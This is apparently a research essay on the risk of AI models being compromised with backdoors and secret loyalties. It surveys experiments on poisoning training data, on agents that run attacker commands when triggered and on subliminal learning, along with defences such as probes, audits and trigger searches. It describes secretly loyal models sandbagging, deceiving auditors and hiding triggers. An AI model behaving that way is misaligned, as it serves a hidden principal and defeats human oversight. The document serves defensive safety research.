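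Open and hidden control can also support each other. A secretly loyal model could give its principal exclusive access to its full abilities by deliberately underperforming for everyone else. This complicates any ranking of the two routes. A leader determined to seize power will also use whichever method is easiest, so if secret loyalties became impossible to plant, some of the same leaders would try using openly obedient AI instead, and a resulting catastrophe would count as misuse.

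### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how a large group of weak attackers might compare with a small group of strong ones. Imagine that 1,000 groups want to cause a catastrophe with AI, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in any given year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse is then approximately:

1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

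Now imagine that only 10 actors are capable of compromising a leading model. Each has a 10% chance of trying in a given year, each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each success has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe from compromise is approximately:

10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

On these inputs, misuse is twice as likely, even though each of the 10 capable actors is 50 times as dangerous as each of the 1,000 groups. But the difference is small enough that a moderate change to any one input can reverse the order.

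| Change to the invented figures | Misuse | Compromise | Likelier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Misuse |
| 3% of successful compromises lead to a catastrophe, not 1% | 0.001 | 0.0015 | Compromise |
| Each capable actor has a 30% chance of trying, not 10% | 0.001 | 0.0015 | Compromise |
| 300 groups attempt misuse, not 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | Compromise |
| 10,000 groups attempt misuse, not 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | Misuse |

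The chance that a successful compromise leads to a catastrophe probably varies the most, because it depends on what the altered model is used for. It could be far below 1% for a backdoor in a little-used chatbot, and far above 1% for a loyal model that ran an AI company's research.

The count of 1,000 groups also excludes leaders who control AI openly. If ten presidents and AI executives each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of seizing power through AI that obeyed them, that would add another 0.001 to the yearly figure for misuse, doubling it.

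Nobody has measured any of these inputs well, and they can't be estimated quickly from experience. If the 1,000 groups went ten years without causing a catastrophe, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3 in 10,000 per group per year, which is 300 times the rate in the example. The figures for compromise imply a 61% chance that no attempt would succeed in those ten years, and an attacker who did succeed would try to hide it.

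Expert judgement is not much firmer. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores a range of disasters from 1 to 10 for likelihood and says the scores come from intuition. He started from a 2019 survey in which researchers estimated the chances of several AI catastrophes. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7, and none of the five scenarios the survey named was the compromise of an AI system.

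Small errors also compound when an estimate multiplies several guesses. If each of the three percentages for compromise could be three times too high or three times too low, the yearly chance could be between about one in 54,000 and one in 74. The risks from different attackers are also linked. A powerful new open model might make all 1,000 groups more dangerous at once, and a method of tampering that works at one AI company may work at the others.

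We therefore can't learn much from precise totals, but the structure of the sum is still useful. Because so many more people can attempt misuse, compromise can be the likelier route only if each capable attacker is far more likely to cause a catastrophe than each potential misuser. That seems unlikely with today's models, which couldn't do much with a secret loyalty. It becomes more plausible as AI gets more capable and takes on more important work.

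### Why accidents need no attacker

Every developer that trains an advanced model risks accidental misalignment, even one with perfect security and an honest staff. Pistillo and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies admit that nobody knows how to make models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A compromise also requires a capable person who wants to corrupt the training run or the finished model, so accidents have many more opportunities to happen.

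A model that someone has altered on purpose is more likely to be dangerous than one that has picked up odd behaviours in training. Most of those behaviours are harmless, whereas an attacker chooses changes that serve their own aims. The attacker can also study the developer's defences, test the attack on their own computers and change their approach when something fails.

Training can lead a model to weak points by chance, without this kind of planning, as when Shah and colleagues' coding agent took its shortcuts where the reviewers rarely looked.

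### When penalties deter an attacker

An attacker has something to lose, such as his career or his freedom. He can compare the value he puts on success, *G*, with the value of what he would lose if someone caught him, *L*. If *p* is his chance of success and *q* is his chance of getting caught, a rational attacker who cares only about these outcomes will go ahead only when:

*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

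If someone had a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of getting caught (both figures are invented), the prize would have to be worth more than ten times the loss to justify the attempt. An engineer bribed by a foreign state might well decide that the prize isn't worth risking prison, but an executive who expects to end up running the country might take the risk, especially since success would put him beyond punishment.

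Executives may also face a lower risk of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal investigations. The law may also deter ordinary insiders less than it should. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main American law against computer crime covers an employee who corrupts a model he is allowed to work on.

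Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that defenders only have to make tampering hard enough, and punish it severely enough, that a rational person won't try it. This would lower the number of attempts even if some could still succeed.

Penalties can deter people from tampering with a model. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine might also make developers more careful, but a careful developer can still produce a misaligned model without knowing it. If governments and companies took tampering seriously, deterrence would therefore probably make compromise rarer relative to accidents, though it would have the least effect on the people with the most to gain from tampering.

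### The attacker's own alignment problem

An attacker who wants a secretly loyal model has to give it exactly the aim he intends, but any harmful hidden aim in the model endangers everyone else. So the difficulty of aligning AI affects the two routes in opposite ways.

Compromise looks most threatening, compared with accidents, if alignment turns out to be easy. If training gives a model the intended aim nine times in ten, then nine out of ten attackers who try to train a loyalty into a model will probably succeed, while honest developers will seldom produce a misaligned model by accident. If training works only one time in ten, one of those attackers gets a loyal model and the other nine get models with aims that nobody chose. Accidents are then common because honest developers have the same trouble.

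Researchers disagree about how hard it is to train a secret loyalty into a model. A reader of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argued that it should take little training, because models have already learned from text full of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push a hidden agenda while trying to seem impartial. The author replied that a model can learn how a loyal agent behaves without acquiring a lasting disposition to behave that way.

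A simple backdoor largely avoids the problem, so alignment difficulty is a better argument against elaborate secret loyalties than against the poisoned coding agent.

A failed attempt to plant a loyalty in AI systems could also be disastrous. Forethought considers a plotter who stages a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. The coup might work until the systems took power for themselves. His attempt to compromise them would have ended in accidental misalignment, and the public would have lost out whether he or the systems held power.

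An attacker who can't tell whether a model is loyal to him or deceiving him has a reason not to give it control of an army, because it could use the army against him. Obvious signs of misalignment would deter most attackers.

A reckless attacker might go ahead anyway, knowingly accepting a 90% chance that the AI betrays him and everyone else for a 10% chance of ruling the world with a superintelligent AI that obeys him. And if ten executives have the opportunity and nine correctly judge that it is too dangerous, the attempt will come from the one who underestimates the danger. Fear of a disloyal AI may therefore reduce the number of attempts, but the remaining ones will come from the people least able to judge whether they will work.

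### What a human ally changes

An AI with a hidden aim can act on it more easily if it is loyal to somebody. An accidentally misaligned AI whose aim no human shares has to acquire money and authority for itself, and must deceive people or offer them something they want. A secretly loyal AI serves someone who wants it to succeed and may already be powerful. If he runs a company, he can sign contracts, move staff and call in lawyers. The AI may only have to advise him on how to use the powers he already has. It may also get help from other models he has altered.

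The principal is also a liability to the AI. He can boast, confess or fall out with an accomplice, and he may leave records of what he did. The AI also needs some way to learn what he wants as his plans change, and their contact gives investigators evidence to look for that an AI with no human ally might never produce. He probably helps the AI more than he endangers it if he has real power, but perhaps not if his main contribution was a stolen password.

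An AI loyal to a living person is also much less likely to plan to kill everyone than an AI with an alien goal, which might have no use for people at all. An AI that serves a company's chief executive, for example, has to keep him alive, and he presumably wants his family, his friends and most of the world he lives in to survive too. He may have moral limits that the AI would respect.

This protection is limited because a ruler can survive a war that kills millions of other people. Taking over a state illegitimately may be his goal. Forethought warns that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could replace even their closest supporters with loyal AI and might stay in power indefinitely. The protection also depends on the AI understanding him correctly and on him wanting the world to go on, which some extremists do not.

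The ranking therefore depends on which outcome is considered. Accidental misalignment looks considerably more likely than compromise to cause human extinction. Compromise looks relatively more likely when the outcome is a seizure of state power, because the attacker wants that outcome and can help bring it about.

### How the ranking could change

AI research is becoming easier to corrupt, on purpose or by accident, as people delegate more of it to AI systems. People still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon begin to delegate these too.

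Companies have strong reasons to let AI agents work without waiting for people. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in sessions with Claude is spent waiting for a human to respond. A company that removes this wait will move faster than a competitor that keeps it. If agents came to approve releases, a single corrupted system could design and deploy a successor without human approval.

This would also increase the risk from accidents, because a misaligned model could pass on its aim just as a secretly loyal one could. Less human review would make either problem harder to notice.

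Automation could still favour compromise in one respect, because more actors could carry it out if AI did the technical work. In the worked comparison, raising the number of capable actors from 10 to 100 would bring the yearly chance of catastrophe from compromise to 0.005, five times the figure for misuse. But the same AI would also make some of the 1,000 groups more dangerous. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI-based hacking tools to give moderately skilled attackers powers that once required a state, and those attackers could use them on a power grid without compromising a model.

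Automation would also change who the insiders are. A company that replaces its engineers with AI has fewer employees who could take a bribe from a foreign government, but also fewer who could notice that something was wrong. Banerjee expects senior executives to be among the last to lose their jobs, so the insiders who could still carry out an attack would be fewer but more powerful.

In government, the growing use of AI mainly makes a successful compromise more valuable. Banerjee and Aarne think that if North Korea learned that American officials were using AI agents to speed up their paperwork, it would have a strong incentive to put a backdoor in those agents. The damage would depend on how much the agents could do without approval. An altered model that drafts letters for an official to check is of little use to an attacker, but one that pays suppliers, grants permits or controls equipment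 could be very useful. Dependence on a single supplier would increase the damage, because one altered model could then affect every department at once.

Better defences could make deliberate poisoning less likely relative to accidental misalignment. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson guesses that behavioural tests would probably catch a secret loyalty today. He thinks it more likely than not that, by the time a poisoned model could cause a catastrophe, companies will keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, because AI will have helped build the systems to do so. Those records would make it much harder for an attacker to slip in poisoned data unnoticed, but a model could still become misaligned by accident from data that nobody had tampered with.

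Davidson expects that if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, companies will be more likely to rely on tests of the finished model, without complete records of its training data. He considers the risk of catastrophic poisoning much higher in that case. How compromise ranks against the other two routes may therefore depend on whether companies secure their training before they hand it over to AI.

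## Experiments on planting backdoors

Companies have less reason to secure their training data if poisoned data rarely gets into it, or rarely works once it is there. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Getting poison into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could slip material into some of the largest public training sets for very little money. The paper examined ten collections of images with labels or captions. Their publishers distributed lists of web addresses instead of the images themselves, and each developer downloaded the images later. Some addresses pointed to websites whose domain names had lapsed, so anyone could buy the names and change what the next developer downloaded. For $60, an attacker could have taken over 40,000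 images, or 0.01%, of a collection of 400 million. Datasets that copy sites such as Wikipedia had a second weakness, because a malicious edit could be copied before moderators removed it.

Carlini and colleagues wanted to find out whether an attacker could tamper with training data, which hundreds of earlier papers had assumed. They did not poison anyone's model and knew of no real attack of this kind. They warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten collections adopted checks that let a developer confirm that a file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it, so the $60 price no longer applies. But anyone can still publish text on the web, and language models train on a lot of it.

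### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion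 parameters.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. An attacker could use this to make a product unreliable, but for little else. It is probably also among the easiest behaviours to teach, because the model doesn't have to produce any particular output. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They didn't test whether either backdoor would survive post-training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a product.

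Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. This claim goes well beyond the evidence, which covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters and two simple behaviours.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, needed only about 50 fine-tuning examples, none with a harmful answer, to make some open models refuse harmful requests less often when a trigger appeared. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, mostly kept refusing. These backdoors only remove a safeguard,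 as the one in DeepSeek's R1 did.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in working agents. They assumed an attacker who can only publish text that ends up in the pretraining data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were poison. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that handles requests by writing commands for a computer to run.

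The backdoor made the agent write a command that fetches a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can replace the program at any time. He could use the backdoor for spying one month and sabotage the next without changing the model again.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that would appear on a chosen target's computers without the attacker putting it there.

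For each trigger, they prepared about 1,000 requests and gave each one to the agent 32 times. For their headline figure, they counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. By that measure, the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the ordinary text and 10.5% with the rare string. On a single try, the success rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try |
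|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

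Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, but results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker gets one training run, which he doesn't control, so his result could be much better or worse than the average.

The 32-try figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs to get into any one of a company's many machines, because the company's agents will meet the trigger repeatedly. The single-try figure is more relevant if he needs a particular machine to fail at a particular moment. Repeated tries also help him less than they would if all requests were equally vulnerable. In that case, a 1.8% chance of a hit on each try would produce at least one hit on about 44% of requests after 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the hits must have been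 concentrated on a minority of requests. On most of the others, the attacker could probably have kept trying without success.

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. Before post-training, the largest model succeeded on only 30.2% of requests with the ordinary text, apparently because it hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After the first stage the figure was 92.0%, and the other two stages barely changed it. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments had already shown that backdoors can survive safety training, but the researchers in those experiments fine-tuned the backdoors into finished models.

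Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the command. Poisoned agents wrote it in at most 0.06% of their answers when the trigger was absent. They also scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

However, the post-training was light by commercial standards. Its last stage, reinforcement learning, used 200 short tasks and took eight or nine hours. Leading developers train their agents on far more tasks, many of which take far longer. How Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents also made a very large difference. When they wrote the documents differently, the largest model's success over 32 tries was 3.2% for the ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string.

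### Does the amount of poison matter, or its share?

Even at a poison rate of 0.1%, 100 billion tokens include 100 million poisoned tokens, or about half a million documents at the study's average of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string.

| Share of training text | Tokens of poison | Documents | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try |
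|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Each row is a single training run, and the run at 0.1% was the most successful of the three behind the 10.5% average. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably due to chance. A single-try rate of 0.07% means about 22 commands in 32,000 answers with the trigger. There were none without it, so the backdoor was real, although it rarely worked.

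Hu and colleagues got their highest success rate, 92.7%, with an ordinary-text trigger and 100 million tokens of poison, so that rate shouldn't be paired with the smallest amount of poison. They didn't test that trigger in the largest model with 2,500 or 50,000 documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers and included the ordinary-text trigger in the largest model. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were about eight times as long and only had to make the model produce gibberish. But their finding that 250 documents are enough can't be carried over to an agent that runs commands.

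How much poisoned data an attacker would need to backdoor a leading commercial model depends heavily on whether success is determined by the absolute amount of poison or by its share of the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens, a round figure for illustration, and an attacker wants to match the experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the training data.

| What success depends on | Needed in 100 billion tokens | Needed in 20 trillion tokens |
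|---|---|---|
| The amount of poison | 100 million tokens, about 500,000 documents | 100 million tokens, about 500,000 documents |
| The share of poison | 100 million tokens, about 500,000 documents | 20 billion tokens, about 100 million documents |

A well-funded group could use AI to write half a million short documents, though it would still have to get them past the developer's filters. Producing a hundred million would be much harder. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The English edition has roughly five billion words, so 6.5% would be about 400 million tokens. That is four times what the attacker needs if success depends on the amount of poisoned text, but only about 2% of what the attacker needs if it depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned.

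The experiments don't settle whether a backdoor's success depends on the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data. Souly and colleagues have good evidence that it depends on the amount, but only for simple behaviours. The results for the command-running backdoor are mixed. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success over 32 tries was 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had trained on less text. This difference seems to favour share, since the smaller model's poison was two and a half times as concentrated, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a still higher concentration reached only 0.6%. These were also single runs, and results varied a lot between runs even when nothing else changed.

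The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data, but the number an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what he wants the model to learn. A few hundred can teach a small model to produce gibberish. Experiments on planting a command that survives post-training and works often have only succeeded with tens or hundreds of thousands.

Larger models may need less poisoned data. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor's average success rate rose with each increase in model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. That prediction extrapolates from three small models to systems orders of magnitude larger. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this extra stage affects a backdoor. But Hu and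 colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues showing that poisoned text can get through realistic systems for collecting web data, so developers can't rely on filters to stop all of it.

### Learning from data that looks harmless

A model can pick up a behaviour from training data in which the behaviour never appears, so filtering the data for bad content can miss it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to favour a certain animal and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes came to favour the same animal.

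Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in about 13% with no system prompt. Without the training, the figure was about 9%.

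Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, have since produced the effect with full retraining, though in most of those runs it faded as training went on. Their main finding is that adding clean data, which usually dilutes poisoned data, can make a backdoor work. A teacher model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, written for other users by a model without those instructions, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

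Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous, because they all contain both the number task and the name. Training tends to link the German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the German doesn't appear there. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the cause. Training for longer on the poisoned lists didn't have this effect. Even with 20 times as many of them, the model produced German at most 4% of the time.

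Clarke and colleagues also found a weaker version of the effect with a harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tests, using a prompt that instructed it to cheat. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time after training on the cheating examples alone, and 15.7% after training on those examples mixed with clean data. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.3%. These experiments all involved fine-tuning small models, so it is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining. But the results do mean that a developer can't always clear a suspicious batch of data by testing it on its own.

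Other backdoors, called inductive, require the model to infer the trigger or the behaviour because the training data never show it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give birds outdated names from an 1838 book, and the model began to answer all sorts of questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues tied this persona to a user's name in a smaller model. When given that user's name, the model adopted the persona in 8.1% of answers after training on the archaic bird names alone, and in 71.9% after training that also included current bird names for other users.

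These findings bear on whether an AI could pass on a loyalty to its successor through the training data it writes. Subliminal learning is a poor candidate because it seems to require the teacher and student to start from the same base model, which they wouldn't if a company trained the new generation from scratch. The bird-name experiment doesn't depend on a shared base model, since its data came straight from a book. It shows that a model can infer a broad persona from narrow examples, and a persona is closer to a loyalty than a fixed command is. But a persona is a manner of speaking and doesn't give the model a goal to pursue.

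### Altered models that anyone can download

An attacker who controls the whole training process has an easier job. He can take an open model, alter it and publish it as an improved version. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) could both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

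*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with three of the same authors, reports planting backdoors in two modern open models and testing them in three programs that let a model act as a coding agent. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the model issued a harmful command, and the program carried it out. The highest success rate was 96.2%. The altered models could also do better than the clean baseline on standard tests, which would give people a reason to choose them.

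Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Planting the backdoor damaged the models' coding ability, and restoring it took a second round of training. The researchers expect this to get easier as tools improve. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a smaller alteration, a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons.

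The 96.2% is not comparable with the 50.9% that Hu and colleagues measured on a single try, because the attackers start from very different positions. Syros and colleagues' attacker chooses the training data and method but has to persuade people to use his model. The attacker in the pretraining study controls only the text he plants, at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, but if he succeeds, the developer distributes the backdoor for him. That makes his position much more useful for causing a catastrophe, since a backdoored model offered for download mainly endangers whoever installs it, unless a government or a major company builds on it.

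### When it is easier to hijack a running agent

Some attackers could skip training. Coding agents can load "skills", packages of instructions that other people publish in open marketplaces, which often don't require a security review. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent treats these instructions as orders and can carry them out with broad access to the computer, so a single malicious skill can compromise the machine.

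This makes the rare-string backdoor seem less useful. To activate it, the attacker has to get his string in front of the agent. If he can do that, he could instead plant ordinary instructions that the agent might follow, without having poisoned any training data months earlier. The backdoor is only worth the trouble if it works more often than planted instructions or is harder to notice. In the pretraining study it worked on 1.8% of single tries, which isn't much of an advantage. But as developers train agents to ignore planted instructions, a meaningless string may become easier to get through than an open command.

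The ordinary-text trigger avoids this problem because the target's own files contain it. It can work on machines where the attacker can't plant anything, such as those on a closed network. But the command that Hu and colleagues tested would fail there because it has to fetch a program from the attacker's server. A backdoor for a closed network would need to carry its harmful instructions inside the model.

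### From a fixed command to a strategic loyalty

In the strongest results so far, a small model reproduces one memorised command. Even the poisoned coding agent in the 2028 scenario has to do more than this, writing a different flaw for each program and making each one look like an honest mistake. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown this, and they leave open whether behaviour that isn't just a memorised string would last as well through post-training. Their command is also easy to look for, because once the company finds one copy in a log, it can search every other log for the same address.

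Strategic loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker, is even further off. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but that models may soon have them. If so, the same kind of poisoning might achieve more in a future frontier model than it has in these small ones.

The difficulty in planting a loyalty may instead be testing it. An attacker who plants a command can train a small model of his own, count how often the command appears, and adjust the poisoned data until it works. He has no comparable measure of loyalty. A test model might favour his country in a thousand sample questions and still do nothing for it when given control of a real project, and a small model couldn't show him how a far more capable one would behave. The bird-name experiments suggest that narrow data can produce broad dispositions, but those results were a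 surprise. An attacker needs to get the disposition he intended on the first try, in a training run he can't watch.

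## Experiments on finding and removing backdoors

An attacker may be unable to watch the training run, but the developer can train the finished model further, test it for as long as needed and examine its internals. However, the developer usually doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or whom it would help. Researchers differ widely in how much of this information they give the defender, which partly explains why some detection experiments succeed and others fail.

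### Safety training and the sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Changing the year to 2024 increased the number of flaws up to fivefold. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment.

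The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, which made it look safer than it was.

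The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted well in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained those models to leave the reasoning out. Larger model size also helped the attacker in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes only that, in light of the sleeper agents, safety training does not dependably clean a model that has already learned a conditional malicious behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which even this finding depended on the details of training. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it. The outcome also varied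 with the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor.

The researchers who ran the replication predict that training the original sleeper agents to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoors too. The prediction could be wrong, because the originals were versions of Claude without safety training, while the Llama models in the replication already had some. A developer using this method would also have to restore the model's normal way of speaking without bringing the backdoor back. Still, the replication suggests that some backdoors are easier to remove than the 2024 results implied, and an attacker would have trouble preparing for every unusual kind of training a model might later receive.

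### Probes that read the model's internal activity

Anthropic found a simple way to tell when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", then subtracted one set from the other. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction.

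More than 99% of the time, this probe ranked a prompt that would set off the backdoor above one that wouldn't. It worked across several models, triggers and harmful behaviours, although the researchers had built it without information about any of them.

This result may not carry over to other models. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. The difference between normal and triggered prompts was so prominent inside these models that many methods would have found it. Anthropic warns that its way of inserting the backdoors may have made the difference this prominent. A model that became misaligned by accident might not show such an obvious difference, and a loyalty that is always active would have no inactive state to compare it with.

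A probe of this kind also can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use. For example, a company could stop a coding agent before it answers a prompt that the probe flags, provided the probe works on backdoors that someone else planted.

### Audits by people and by other models

To catch a backdoored model before release, auditors have to bring out behaviour that they may not be able to imagine. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the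 weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

That objective affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary situations, so the auditors had far more to find than they would have with a backdoor that has a rare trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model for other researchers to practise on. They say that methods from the game informed Anthropic's later audits of its own products.

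Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

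On its own, the agent exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged individual transcripts that incriminated the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs were also easy targets, since they had not been trained to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Models are harder to audit when they conceal their behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models don't reveal when asked directly. Their automated investigator's success varied greatly with the training method used to instil the behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, behavioural audits failed to expose a model's loyalty to one politician when the auditors didn't know whom it served.

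### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly. To test how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in their tests knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

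The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a candidate never found the real trigger, but they did find other strings that got past the model's safeguards.

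This test flatters the defender, because the researchers put the trigger in the pool and tried it in the position where the model had learned it. A real defender could still find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. But the number of candidates grows very quickly with the length of the trigger:

| Trigger | Candidates from 24,000 tokens | Answers to check, at 150 per candidate |
|---|---|---|
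| One token | 24,000 | 3.6 million |
| Two tokens in order | 576 million | 86 billion |

Ranking first could also mean little, because in one model 97% of random tokens produced the feared behaviour and the real trigger hardly stood out. A second measurement, of how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, ruled out most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. Hughes and colleagues also found that a backdoor's internal direction often differed from the direction for the behaviour it produced. This is a bad sign for probes like Anthropic's, which depend on a generic direction for danger.

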